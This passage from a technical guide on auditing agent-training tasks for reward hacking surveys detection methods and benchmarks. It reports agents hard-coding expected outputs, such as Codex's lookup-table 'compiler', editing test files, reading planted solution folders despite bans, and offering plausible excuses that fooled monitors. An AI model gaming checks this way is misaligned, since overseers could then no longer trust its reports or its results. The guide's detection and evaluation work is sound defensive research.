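If the final attacks succeed, the auditor can repair the task again, but the next final test needs new attack attempts. Otherwise the auditor would be using the same results to decide when to stop repairing and to measure whether the repairs worked.

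Some tasks have to be removed from the set because no patch can fix them. Zhong and colleagues describe one in which the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, and the verifier can't inspect the underlying disk. The alternatives are to redesign the grading setup or to judge the agent's actions. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* takes the second approach for its public rankings, requiring a trajectory for every passing run and giving zero reward to runs that hacked the task, for instance by finding the solution online.

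## Recognising a pass that did not do the task

Attacks show whether an agent can cheat on a task, but anyone reading the runs from a training set needs to know whether a particular pass came from doing the task.

### Passes that prove nothing

Engineers who verify chip designs mathematically have long dealt with a similar problem. Suppose a chip must reply to every request within ten clock cycles. A faulty design in which no request can ever arrive passes, because it never has to reply. Engineers call such a pass *vacuous*. To detect one, they replace part of the requirement (here, the reply) with something impossible and repeat the verification. If the design still passes, no request ever arrives, and the first pass was no evidence that the chip replies.

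Vacuous passes also occur in formal-proof tasks. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is easy to prove, whatever it claims. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite an audit that reported 4,833 findings across five formal-proof benchmarks, including vacuous and unprovable statements. The audit confirmed 398 of the findings mechanically.

The equivalent in ordinary software is code that runs during a test without affecting anything the test inspects. Schuler and Zeller (2011), in *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, proposed a measure that leaves such code out. It starts from each value that a test compares with an expected one and traces back through the run to the statements that influenced it:

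checked coverage = executed statements that influence a checked value ÷ all executed statements

If a test executes 100 statements and only 40 influence the value it checks, checked coverage is 40%. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) reports that Schuler and Zeller tested the measure by deleting a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the comparisons from test suites. Checked coverage fell, and it was more sensitive to the deletions than mutation testing was.

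A statement can influence a value that a test checks even though changing the statement would not make the test fail. *Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) gives the example of a function that decides whether two intervals touch without overlapping. One test uses a touching pair and another an overlapping pair. The code that decides whether the intervals touch influences both answers, so it counts as checked. But if that code is changed to return "touching" every time, both tests still pass, because the overlapping pair still fails the no-overlap condition. A third test, with two intervals far apart, catches the change.

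Rahman and colleagues therefore test each branch in a program directly. They force it to go the other way, rerun the tests that reached it and see whether any now fails. In eleven Java projects, 18% of the branch outcomes that the tests had executed could be changed without making any test fail. The tests also missed 19% of the changes to outcomes that the tracing method had counted as checked.

### Checking one run in four steps

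The same experiment works on a single suspicious pass. In the Java task described earlier, for example, an agent has to repair a program that turns an event log into monthly totals. All five tests read only the finished report.

First, before looking at any run, the auditor lists the effects that any real solution must have. Here, the program must compile, a Java process must read the log and write the report, and all five tests must run. The list should name effects rather than methods, because a requirement such as "the date pattern in the original file has changed" would wrongly flag an agent that replaced all the date-handling code. Writing the list beforehand also makes it harder for the auditor to settle for whatever evidence turns up in a plausible run. But the list includes only effects that somebody thought of, and a hack can produce all of them. For example, a Java program that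 opens the log, ignores its contents and prints memorised totals would satisfy every item.

The second step is to confirm the list using records that the agent can't write, such as test results from a separate grading machine, a comparison of the final files with a saved copy of the starting ones, and a list of processes kept by the container's host computer. The agent's closing message and any log inside its workspace don't count.

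These records need enough detail to show whether the tests were replaced. Zeng and colleagues moved the grading of an Astropy task to a fresh machine, but the transfer included the agent's whole project folder, so submitted tests could still replace the genuine ones. The number of tests run would look normal after such a swap, but comparing the test files with the originals would reveal it. Even accurate records show only that something ran, not whether its output was correct.

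The third step is to undo the agent's key change and grade the run again. In the Java task, the auditor restores the original program, deletes the report, runs the program and applies the tests. The old report would still pass if it were left in place, making an honest run look like a hack. After an honest repair, undoing the change makes the run fail. If the run still passes, something other than that change is producing the totals.

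A failure after the undo is weaker evidence, because undoing a hack also removes the reward. In the virtual-display task, deleting the fake xrandr would turn the pass into a failure too. The auditor can learn more by also applying the apparent fix, and nothing else, to a fresh workspace:

| Run without the apparent fix | Fresh workspace with only the apparent fix | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The apparent fix earned the reward, though it may itself be a shortcut |
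| Passes | Fails | Something else earned the reward |
| Passes | Passes | The run contains two separate ways to pass |
| Fails | Fails | The pass needed both parts, for instance special cases that make up for an incomplete fix |

This assumes that the untouched workspace fails, as the first checks on a new task should have established.

Rahman and colleagues use several controls that are useful here. They keep only tests that pass twice and follow the same path both times, and they rerun the unmodified program for comparison. They don't count a timeout or running out of memory as a detection, and they confirm that each change to the program altered what it did. In their experiments, 53% of the surviving mutants (modified programs that no test detected) had never altered the program's path, so their survival gave no evidence about the checks.

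The undo test can still mislead, because a genuine fix can look unnecessary if the tests never exercise it. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 undetected changes. About a third made no difference to the program's results, and half needed a new test input before any test could detect them.

The last step is to repeat the grading with changed inputs. A newly generated log exposes memorised totals, but not shortcuts that rely on something the old and new inputs share. For example, a program that handles only dates from 2011 passes on every new log from 2011.

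### Changing the names

The safest change is one that should make no difference. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using puzzles about trains. A model reads a description of several eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a logical rule that separates the two groups, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The ordinary verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks whether it gives the right directions. A model can therefore pass by listing the answers ("train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound") without finding any rule.

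Helff and colleagues grade each answer a second time after renaming every train and car. The colours and other attributes stay the same, so a real rule still works. An answer that only lists names fails because those names are gone. An answer that passes the first grading but not the second counts as a shortcut. The method needs only the model's final answer, so the model doesn't have to attempt the puzzle again.

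The table shows results on 1,000 puzzles, of which 250 were in the hardest group.

| Model | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on all puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

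Some shortcuts were disguised. GPT-5 wrote one as a general rule whose conditions named individual cars, so it was still a list. The renaming test rejects this answer automatically, though a reader skimming the answers might accept it.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. At low effort, GPT-5 mini solved few hard puzzles, but it took no shortcuts until it had more time to reason. Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards, since none of the models without such training took shortcuts. The comparison isn't clean, because two Olmo-3 models with this training took none either, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

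Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary verifier and the other by the renaming verifier. For the first copy, the scores from the two verifiers began to diverge around step 250, and by the end the ordinary verifier scored it about 3.5 points higher out of 10 than the renaming verifier did. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of puzzle.

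For other tasks, the auditor can rename test files, folders, customers or record numbers and run the submitted program again. Renaming would not expose a rule that describes each eastbound train by its exact colours and load, because those stay the same. The auditor needs to test such a rule on new trains.

### Combining features in held-out tests

*Held-out tests* are checks that the agent never sees and that don't affect its reward. They are most useful when they differ from the visible tests in a planned way. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has two sets of tests for each of 30 large programming tasks, which range from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine features that must work together according to the instruction. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping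 rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a held-out test does all three in one query.

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those with over 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the solution's size, though size is a poor predictor of the gap in a single run (R² = 0.21).

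The clearest hack came from a task to write a C compiler. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The submitted "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run discarded the genuine compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

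Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, but they report that deliberate exploits were rare. Most gaps came from programs whose features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. That database is half finished, and nothing about it suggests that the agent was trying to fool the tests.

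Another case suggests that part of the gap comes from the tests themselves. Zhao and colleagues graded a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision and without any contact with SpecBench. The compiler can't have been built to exploit the visible tests, yet it still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. An auditor should therefore measure the gap for a solution known to be honest before treating a gap as evidence of cheating. A gap of zero also needs checking, because some of the C compilers with no gap didn't work.

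Zhao and colleagues also tried adding combined tests to the visible set. The gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points. The database figures are coarse because there were only 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9 points. Making the held-out tests visible also means the auditor needs new ones.

A simpler design hides a random selection of the existing tests from the agent. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) did this with 154 hard programming-contest problems. It hid 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, and put the rest in a file that the agent could read and edit. It tested Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI on every problem.

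In 14 of the 462 runs, the submission passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Human reviewers classed seven of these as hacks and three as *heuristics*, programs that exploit a pattern in the tests without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Three more heuristics passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the hidden tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. Random hidden tests are good at exposing memorised answers, but a heuristic can pass them all by exploiting what the tests have in common.

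### Judges and edited test files

Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests with two other detectors. One flagged an agent whenever it changed or deleted a test file. The other was a language-model judge that read the problem and the final code and labelled the code a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt.

Every solution the file alarm flagged was correct. Only Gemini triggered it, mostly by deleting the test script after all the tests had passed, apparently out of a habit of tidying up. The agents that hardcoded expected answers didn't touch the test files. An edit to a test file is a good reason to read a run, but it doesn't show whether the agent did the task.

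The GPT-5 judge did much better. In 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code, including 12 confirmed cases, it raised one false alarm on well-posed problems and missed nothing that the reviewers knew of. The reviewers read only 27 runs, almost all of them flagged by a detector, so they could have missed a hack that no detector noticed. The programs were also short, which makes them easier to judge than changes to a large project.

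Most of GPT-5's errors concerned nine flawed problems whose tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instruction. These problems also provoked far more cheating:

| Agent | Typed in answers on 145 sound problems | Typed in answers on 9 flawed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI | 0% | 22.2% |

With nine problems, the last column amounts to two to four runs per agent. Still, an auditor who finds a hard-coded answer should check whether an honest solution can pass the test, because fixing the test may remove the reason for the hack.

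Judges have more trouble with actions that look routine. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge an agent that had used the project history to retrieve a published fix. Claude called this "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after reading a report that described it. Seeing the agent's reasoning can help a judge, but OpenAI researchers warned in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that rewarding a model for clean-looking reasoning can teach it to hide the hack.

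### Comparing runs to find unknown hacks

An auditor can't put a hack in the judge's instructions, or in a list of expected evidence, before anyone has thought of it. Hodoscope is a tool for finding such hacks by comparing groups of runs. The groups could be different models on one benchmark, or one model on two versions of a task. The tool works as follows:

1. Split each trajectory into single actions, such as one command and its result.
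2. Have a language model describe each action in two short lines, what the agent did and why, without names from the particular project.
3. Convert the descriptions to numbers and place them on a two-dimensional map, so that similar actions lie close together.
4. At each point on the map, subtract the average density of the other groups from the density of the group under study.
5. Show a person actions from the areas with the largest differences, spread out so that they aren't all alike.

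The tool never labels an action as cheating. A person reads the selected actions and decides.

Zhong and colleagues used it to find a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from software libraries. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, ran unusually many commands to search the project history, where it found the removed code. After the maintainers deleted the history, its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% and its runs took nearly four times as long. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks, while the others lost two each, which could partly be chance.

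To measure the saving in effort, the researchers counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed hack, averaged over ten repetitions:

| Group under study and comparison | Hack to find | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 and other models on Commit0 | Copying from project history | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5 on impossible tasks and on ordinary ones | Changing test files | 4 | 62 | 91 |
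| iQuest-Coder and four other models on SWE-bench | Copying from project history | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Comparing groups made a large difference only for GPT-5. In the other two cases, showing examples from the densest parts of the map was nearly enough. The counts also hold only if the reviewer starts with the group that contains the hack, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which group that is.

The comparison can't reveal a hack that all groups use equally often, and a hack that occurs in a single run may be too rare to form a visible cluster. Hodoscope is therefore best for deciding which runs to read and which new checks to write. A reviewer can then use the four steps to test whether a particular run passed by doing the task.

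### Passes that are hard to classify

A legitimate but unusual solution may lack an effect that the auditor listed as expected. Suppose the auditor of the Java task listed a change to the original source file, but an agent wrote a new class and left the old file unused. If the new class gives correct totals for new logs, the tests fail without it, and the process records show that it ran, the list was wrong and the auditor should correct it. If nobody can explain how a run passed, the auditor should label it "unexplained" until someone has investigated. Zeng and colleagues' judge also allows this label.

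An agent can also tamper with the tests and still do the task. In one EvilGenie run, Gemini edited the test script, apparently to fix a supposed error in its input handling, and removed the time limit in the process. Gabor and colleagues class this as reward hacking, but the submitted program was correct and passed the original script. Recording tampering separately from correctness avoids forcing such a run into one category, and lets a builder penalise the tampering without marking the solution wrong.

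A pass on a half-solved task, like the database that couldn't combine its features, is usually an ordinary false accept. The auditor should record which requirements fail and add tests for them, whatever the agent intended. Intent matters more if the code recognises particular tests, since that suggests the agent was working towards the reward rather than the task.

Code that combines special cases with a real solution needs the most careful reading. In one EvilGenie problem, the tests required different numbers of decimal places for different answers, with no stated rule. Claude calculated each answer correctly, then compared it with a list of known answers to choose the format. GPT-5 flagged the list as a hack, but the human reviewers disagreed. Deleting the list would change only the format of the answers, not their values, so the fault is in the test, which should accept any numerically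 equal answer.

If deleting the special cases makes the answers themselves wrong, the run is at least partly a hack, no matter how much of the other work is real. With partial credit, such special cases can add a lot to the reward. Under Shen and colleagues' formula, a program that passes three of five tests without special cases gets a reward of 0.6. If the agent hard-codes the answers to the other two, the reward rises to 1.2, so half of it comes from the special cases.

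## Measuring hack detectors with planted loopholes and impossible tasks

Every hack detector raises some false alarms on clean runs and misses some hacks. An auditor can count the false alarms by reading the flagged runs, but usually nobody reads the thousands of unflagged ones, so the missed hacks go uncounted. EvilGenie had this problem because its reviewers read almost no runs that a detector hadn't flagged.

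*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that collecting more of the same data doesn't help a monitor that sees only the training record detect hacks. The verifier gives the same rewards whether its accepted answers are all correct or include some hacks, so the record looks the same in both cases and the monitor flags runs equally often. A useful detector needs outside information, such as new tests or a judge's reading of the instruction. To measure the detector's errors, the auditor needs runs already known to contain hacks or not. Researchers get such runs by building tasks that nobody can pass honestly, or by planting loopholes that record their own use.

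### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the instructions. The *one-off* version changes a single expected value, so that, for example, a function that should return 2 must return 3 to pass. The *conflicting* version keeps the original test and adds a contradictory copy. The prompt tells the agent to follow the written specification and to stop and explain if a test is flawed, so any pass counts as a hack.

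The researchers kept altered tests only if both the original fix and an empty patch failed them. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, leaving 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Another 103 tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and went unchecked because they had no standard solutions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) ran ImpossibleBench on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which hacked 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. Rates were lower on Anthropic's own impossible coding problems, where Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0%, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card. The tasks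 and prompts differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

Prompt wording alone can greatly change the hack rate. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but with the same prompt o3 still hacked 33% of the time. Letting the agent stop and ask for a human lowered GPT-5's rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In Anthropic's impossible computer-use tasks, an instruction against hacking lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

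These experiments mainly give auditors a large collection of known hacks. Zhong and colleagues had language-model monitors review passing runs on impossible tasks, 2,371 from SWE-bench and 193 from LiveCodeBench. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the hacks on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

For some of the hacks the monitor missed, the agent had given a plausible excuse. One task was to make Django use the current names of two database settings instead of the deprecated ones. The altered test required the deprecated name to take precedence when both were present. The agent wrote code that did this and called it backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

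Impossible tasks can't be used to measure false alarms, because every pass on one involves cheating. Zhong and colleagues also ran the monitors on passes from the ordinary tasks, but most of the flagged runs they read were real cheating. The share of ordinary passes that a monitor flags is therefore only an upper limit on its false-alarm rate.

### Loopholes that record their own use

A task with a planted loophole can still be solved honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulated file system to text games such as Wordle and Sudoku. Some games have a hidden file with the solution, and others have a bug in source code that the agent can read. In Wordle, the buggy program completes a short guess with letters from the secret word. In two-player games, the agent can read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.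 Software between the agent and the game records each use of a loophole, so no judge has to decide whether a hack occurred.

Across twelve models, average hack rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. On average, models exploited the bugs in 34.8% of runs and inserted text into the opponent's view in 3.8%. In a separate experiment with five models, forbidding hacks reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. Threatening the model with replacement made little difference, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under pressure.

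*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants a loophole in each of the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. A script adds an `admin` folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each workspace, and file-system watchers log every read or write. Roth and colleagues ran five models under five levels of warning. The table gives the percentage of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

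| Model | No warning | Vague warning about a vulnerability | Warning about a leak | Told to avoid solution and test files | Told not to read the admin folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

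A builder can rarely name a loophole in advance, so the vague warning is the most realistic of the four. It roughly halved the rate for four models but didn't reduce it for Gemini. Even under the explicit ban, GLM-5.2 ran the scripts in the folder, and its later reasoning contained the argument that the instruction forbade only reading their contents.

### Twenty-six exploits and one secure verifier

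The planted files in Terminal-Bench test only one kind of behaviour. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a broader collection called djinn, with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each exploit type has its own faulty verifier, and a single secure verifier grades everything again. The difference between the two rewards measures hacking. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications or error messages, so that a model could in principle work out the exploit.

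EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to observe hacking emerge in reinforcement learning, but the Qwen 3 models it trained, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In the training run EleutherAI shows, the gap between the two rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of those from the unseen types. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%. An auditor who tests a detector on runs from only one model family may therefore collect very few hacks, or an unusual selection of them.

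An auditor can also test a detector by tuning it on 13 of the exploit types and measuring how often it misses the others. This gives a better idea of how it would handle an exploit that nobody has described.

### When the recorded hack may not be one

These methods label runs by a rule instead of a judge's opinion, and the rule can mislabel a particular run. Many of the apparent hacks in djinn were honest attempts with bugs that the faulty verifier's weak tests missed. EleutherAI says newer versions have fewer such cases.

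*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a stricter rule for a similar setup. A submission counts as a confirmed hack only if its code contains one of three known mechanisms, passes the weak verifier, and fails the strict one. This excludes ordinary bugs and exploit code that had no effect. It also excludes hacks that use unknown mechanisms, so a detector tested only on confirmed cases may look better than it is.

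The Terminal-Bench log records that an agent opened a file, but not why. Roth and colleagues describe the readme in the admin folder as an instruction not to explore the folder, but the text they print only explains what the solution and test files are for. An agent given no warning could reasonably treat these files as project documentation. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the test file, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without it. Under the vague warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, when agents normally look around.

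Repeated use of a loophole is better evidence of intent than a single use. In the Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues let models play ten games in a row with memory of the earlier ones, and a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. They still acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity.

A run in which the agent opens the file must also earn the reward to count as a reward hack. An auditor who reuses these runs to test a detector should keep only the passing runs in which the agent used what it read. One way to prove use is to plant an answer that honest work can't produce. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to count jigsaw pieces, but the checker accepts only an eight-digit number that is unrelated to the picture and appears in a planted file. An agent that submits that number can't have got it by counting. The drawback is that no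 agent can pass the task honestly.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) avoids that drawback in its two regression tasks, where an agent builds a model to predict numbers from a table. The public test data contain a planted shortcut that raises the score, along with a genuine pattern that supports honest predictions. The held-out data lack the shortcut, so a drop in score there shows that the agent's model used it.

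A different concern with impossible tasks is that an agent that sees a contradiction may decide the task is broken and try to repair it. Phan and colleagues tested the effect of apparent impossibility in an existing chess evaluation that gave the agent access to a chess engine. The original prompt asked the agent to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do on its own. When they replaced this request with a sentence about playing "other players", GPT-6 Astra's use of the engine fell from 90% to 15% of games, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the drop for Astra is too large to be chance. A high hack rate on impossible tasks may therefore partly reflect confusion about what the user wants.

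### Planted hacks compared with natural ones

Planted loopholes are often easier to find than natural ones. In another Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues varied how well they hid the file containing the solution. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run when the prompt gave its location, and in no runs when they had to look for it. The other three models also hacked less as the file became harder to find.

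How often a model hacks also depends on the type of loophole. The four models that hacked 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench hacked at most 2% of EvilGenie, with 100 samples on each benchmark. Of the four, GLM-5.2 accessed the planted Terminal-Bench files most often but hacked ImpossibleBench least. No single benchmark can represent a training set's own flaws, so an auditor should also plant versions of the exploits found by attacking that set.

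A model may also notice that someone has planted the loophole. *CheatBench* covers ten categories of work and labels runs in which the agent says it suspects a test of its honesty. Agents cheated in 74.6% of those runs and in 62.3% of the others. Phan and colleagues conclude that suspicion doesn't go with less cheating. But the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of suspicion, because an agent can't take bait it hasn't found, and usually won't suspect a test until it finds the bait. The label also misses agents that suspect a test but don't say so. A fairer test would compare only runs in which the agent had already found the bait.

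Direct reminders had a clearer effect. Adding "Don't cheat!" lowered the average score, which mostly reflects cheating rates, from 47.4% to 2.8% for GPT-6 Astra and from 74.9% to 58.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Builders who want to collect hacks to test a detector should leave such reminders out.

The detector can also recognise the planted loophole. A rule that searches for the word "admin" would catch nearly every planted hack in Terminal-Bench and almost no natural ones. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) avoids a similar problem in the Terminal Wrench runs by leaving out the original versions, which still show the prompt asking for a hack. A detector trained on those versions could learn to spot the request instead of the behaviour. Varying the names and locations of planted files and hiding the prompt from the detector reduce this risk.

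An agent can hack a task without touching the planted loophole. The Terminal-Bench watchers monitor only the planted files, and version 2.1 still has the verifier flaws that Rajan found. If a detector correctly flags an agent that used one of those flaws, an auditor who relies on the log will count the flag as a false alarm.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose 2% of passing runs are hacks, and a detector catches 90% of hacks and flags 5% of clean runs. Among 10,000 passes there are 200 hacks and 9,800 clean runs. The detector flags 180 of the hacks and 490 of the clean runs, so the share of flagged runs that are hacks is:

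180 ÷ (180 + 490) ≈ 27%

The detector is still useful for choosing which runs to review. A reviewer who reads the 670 flagged runs finds 180 hacks, compared with about 13 in a random sample of that size. But automatically giving every flagged run zero reward would penalize almost three legitimate runs for each hack.

Test sets often hide this problem because they contain too many hacks. About a third of the 7,114 runs in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* are hacks. At that rate, 90% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

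Detectors that have been tested can do worse than the one in this example. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the Terminal Wrench runs for suspicious behaviour. With the threshold set to flag 5% of legitimate runs, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the hacks. It caught 62% when the agent's reasoning was rewritten to remove explicit mentions of hacking, and 44% when it saw only the agent's actions and their outputs. If 2% of passing runs were hacks, 15% of the flags in that last condition would be correct.

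If both error rates are known, the auditor can also estimate how common hacks are from the share of runs flagged:

hack rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%. When hacks are rare, the estimate is sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. With the same flags, assuming a false-alarm rate of 4% would give an estimated hack rate of 3.1%, and assuming 6% would give 0.8%.

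### Adding a second detector

A second detector with the same accuracy helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's.

| When to flag a run | Hacks flagged, of 200 | Clean runs flagged, of 9,800 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags it | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Both detectors flag it | 162 | about 25 | 87% |
| Either detector flags it | 198 | about 956 | 17% |

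Requiring both is the better rule for removing rewards automatically. When searching for new exploits, it is better to flag on either, because missing an exploit is worse than reading extra runs.

Shared errors reduce the benefit of a second detector, as they do with a second verifier. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, both detectors flag 245 clean runs, and only 40% of the runs they both flag are hacks.

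Detectors can also share blind spots. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) combined a rule with a Gemini monitor. Together they caught every exploit the rule's designers knew about, with one false alarm in 35 honest runs. Both missed *padding*, in which the agent completes extra orders to raise its completion rate. A smaller monitor separated padding from honest runs perfectly in one condition, but its explanations were false, apparently because it mistook added orders for removed ones. A detector that is right for the wrong reason may fail on a new exploit, so auditors should read a sample of its explanations.

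Comparing two detectors also gives a rough estimate of how many hacks both missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 hacks flagged by a rule and 80 flagged by a judge, with 48 flagged by both. The rule caught 48 of the judge's 80, or 60%. If it catches the same share of all hacks, there are 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 in total. The two detectors found 92 different hacks, so they missed about eight. This estimate excludes any kind of hack that neither detector can catch, such as padding, so it would be too low if those hacks occurred.

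### How many planted cases are enough

The miss rate is the number of planted hacks that the detector misses divided by the number planted. For a 95% interval that extends about ten percentage points each way, the auditor needs roughly:

n = 1.96² × m × (1 − m) ÷ 0.1²

where m is the true miss rate. This gives 35 cases for a miss rate of 10%, 62 for 20% and 97 for 50%. Nobody knows the miss rate beforehand, so 100 is a sensible number. Smaller tests leave a lot of doubt. The best result for the stronger monitor in *Hacking or Just Failing?* was 11 of 14 exploits, which is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

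The 100 cases should come from different tasks, because repeated runs on one task tend to succeed or fail together. An auditor who wants separate miss rates for faked outputs and replaced tools needs 100 cases of each.

Collecting these runs is affordable. Roth and colleagues spent about $2,500 on 2,225 Terminal-Bench runs, or $1.12 each. Claude Opus 5 opened the planted files in 30.7% of runs when it wasn't warned, so getting 100 such runs would take about 326 attempts and cost around $370. The auditor would need more, since some of the runs that open the files will fail the task or not use the files.

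The false-alarm rate needs a much larger sample, because a small error in it changes how far every flag can be trusted. Estimating a rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 runs that are presumed clean. People can't check that many by hand, so it makes sense to run the detector on all of them and read only the flagged runs, which should number about 90. Any real hacks found among those are subtracted from the false-alarm count.

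## Deciding which flaws to fix and watching for hacks during training

An audit usually finds more flaws than anyone can repair. Zeng and colleagues classify 22% of their terminal tasks as hackable, and at that rate a set of 10,000 tasks would need 2,200 repairs. Some flaws would barely affect training, while others could ruin it, depending mainly on whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

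### When errors are random

Suppose a verifier passes 20% of wrong results (its *false-accept rate*) and fails 10% of correct ones (its *false-reject rate*). A wrong result then earns 0.2 on average and a correct one earns 0.9, so being right is worth 0.7 more than being wrong. With a perfect verifier it would be worth 1. In general, the difference is:

J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate

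GRPO compares attempts with each other, so the difference matters more than the average. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors, explain that J scales the learning signal when errors are random, meaning the chance of an error depends only on whether the result is correct. If J is positive, the policy still learns, but more slowly. If J is zero, the reward carries no information, and if J is negative, wrong results earn more than correct ones.

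Training can still work when many rewards are wrong at random. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. When half the rewards were reversed, J was zero and the model learned nothing.

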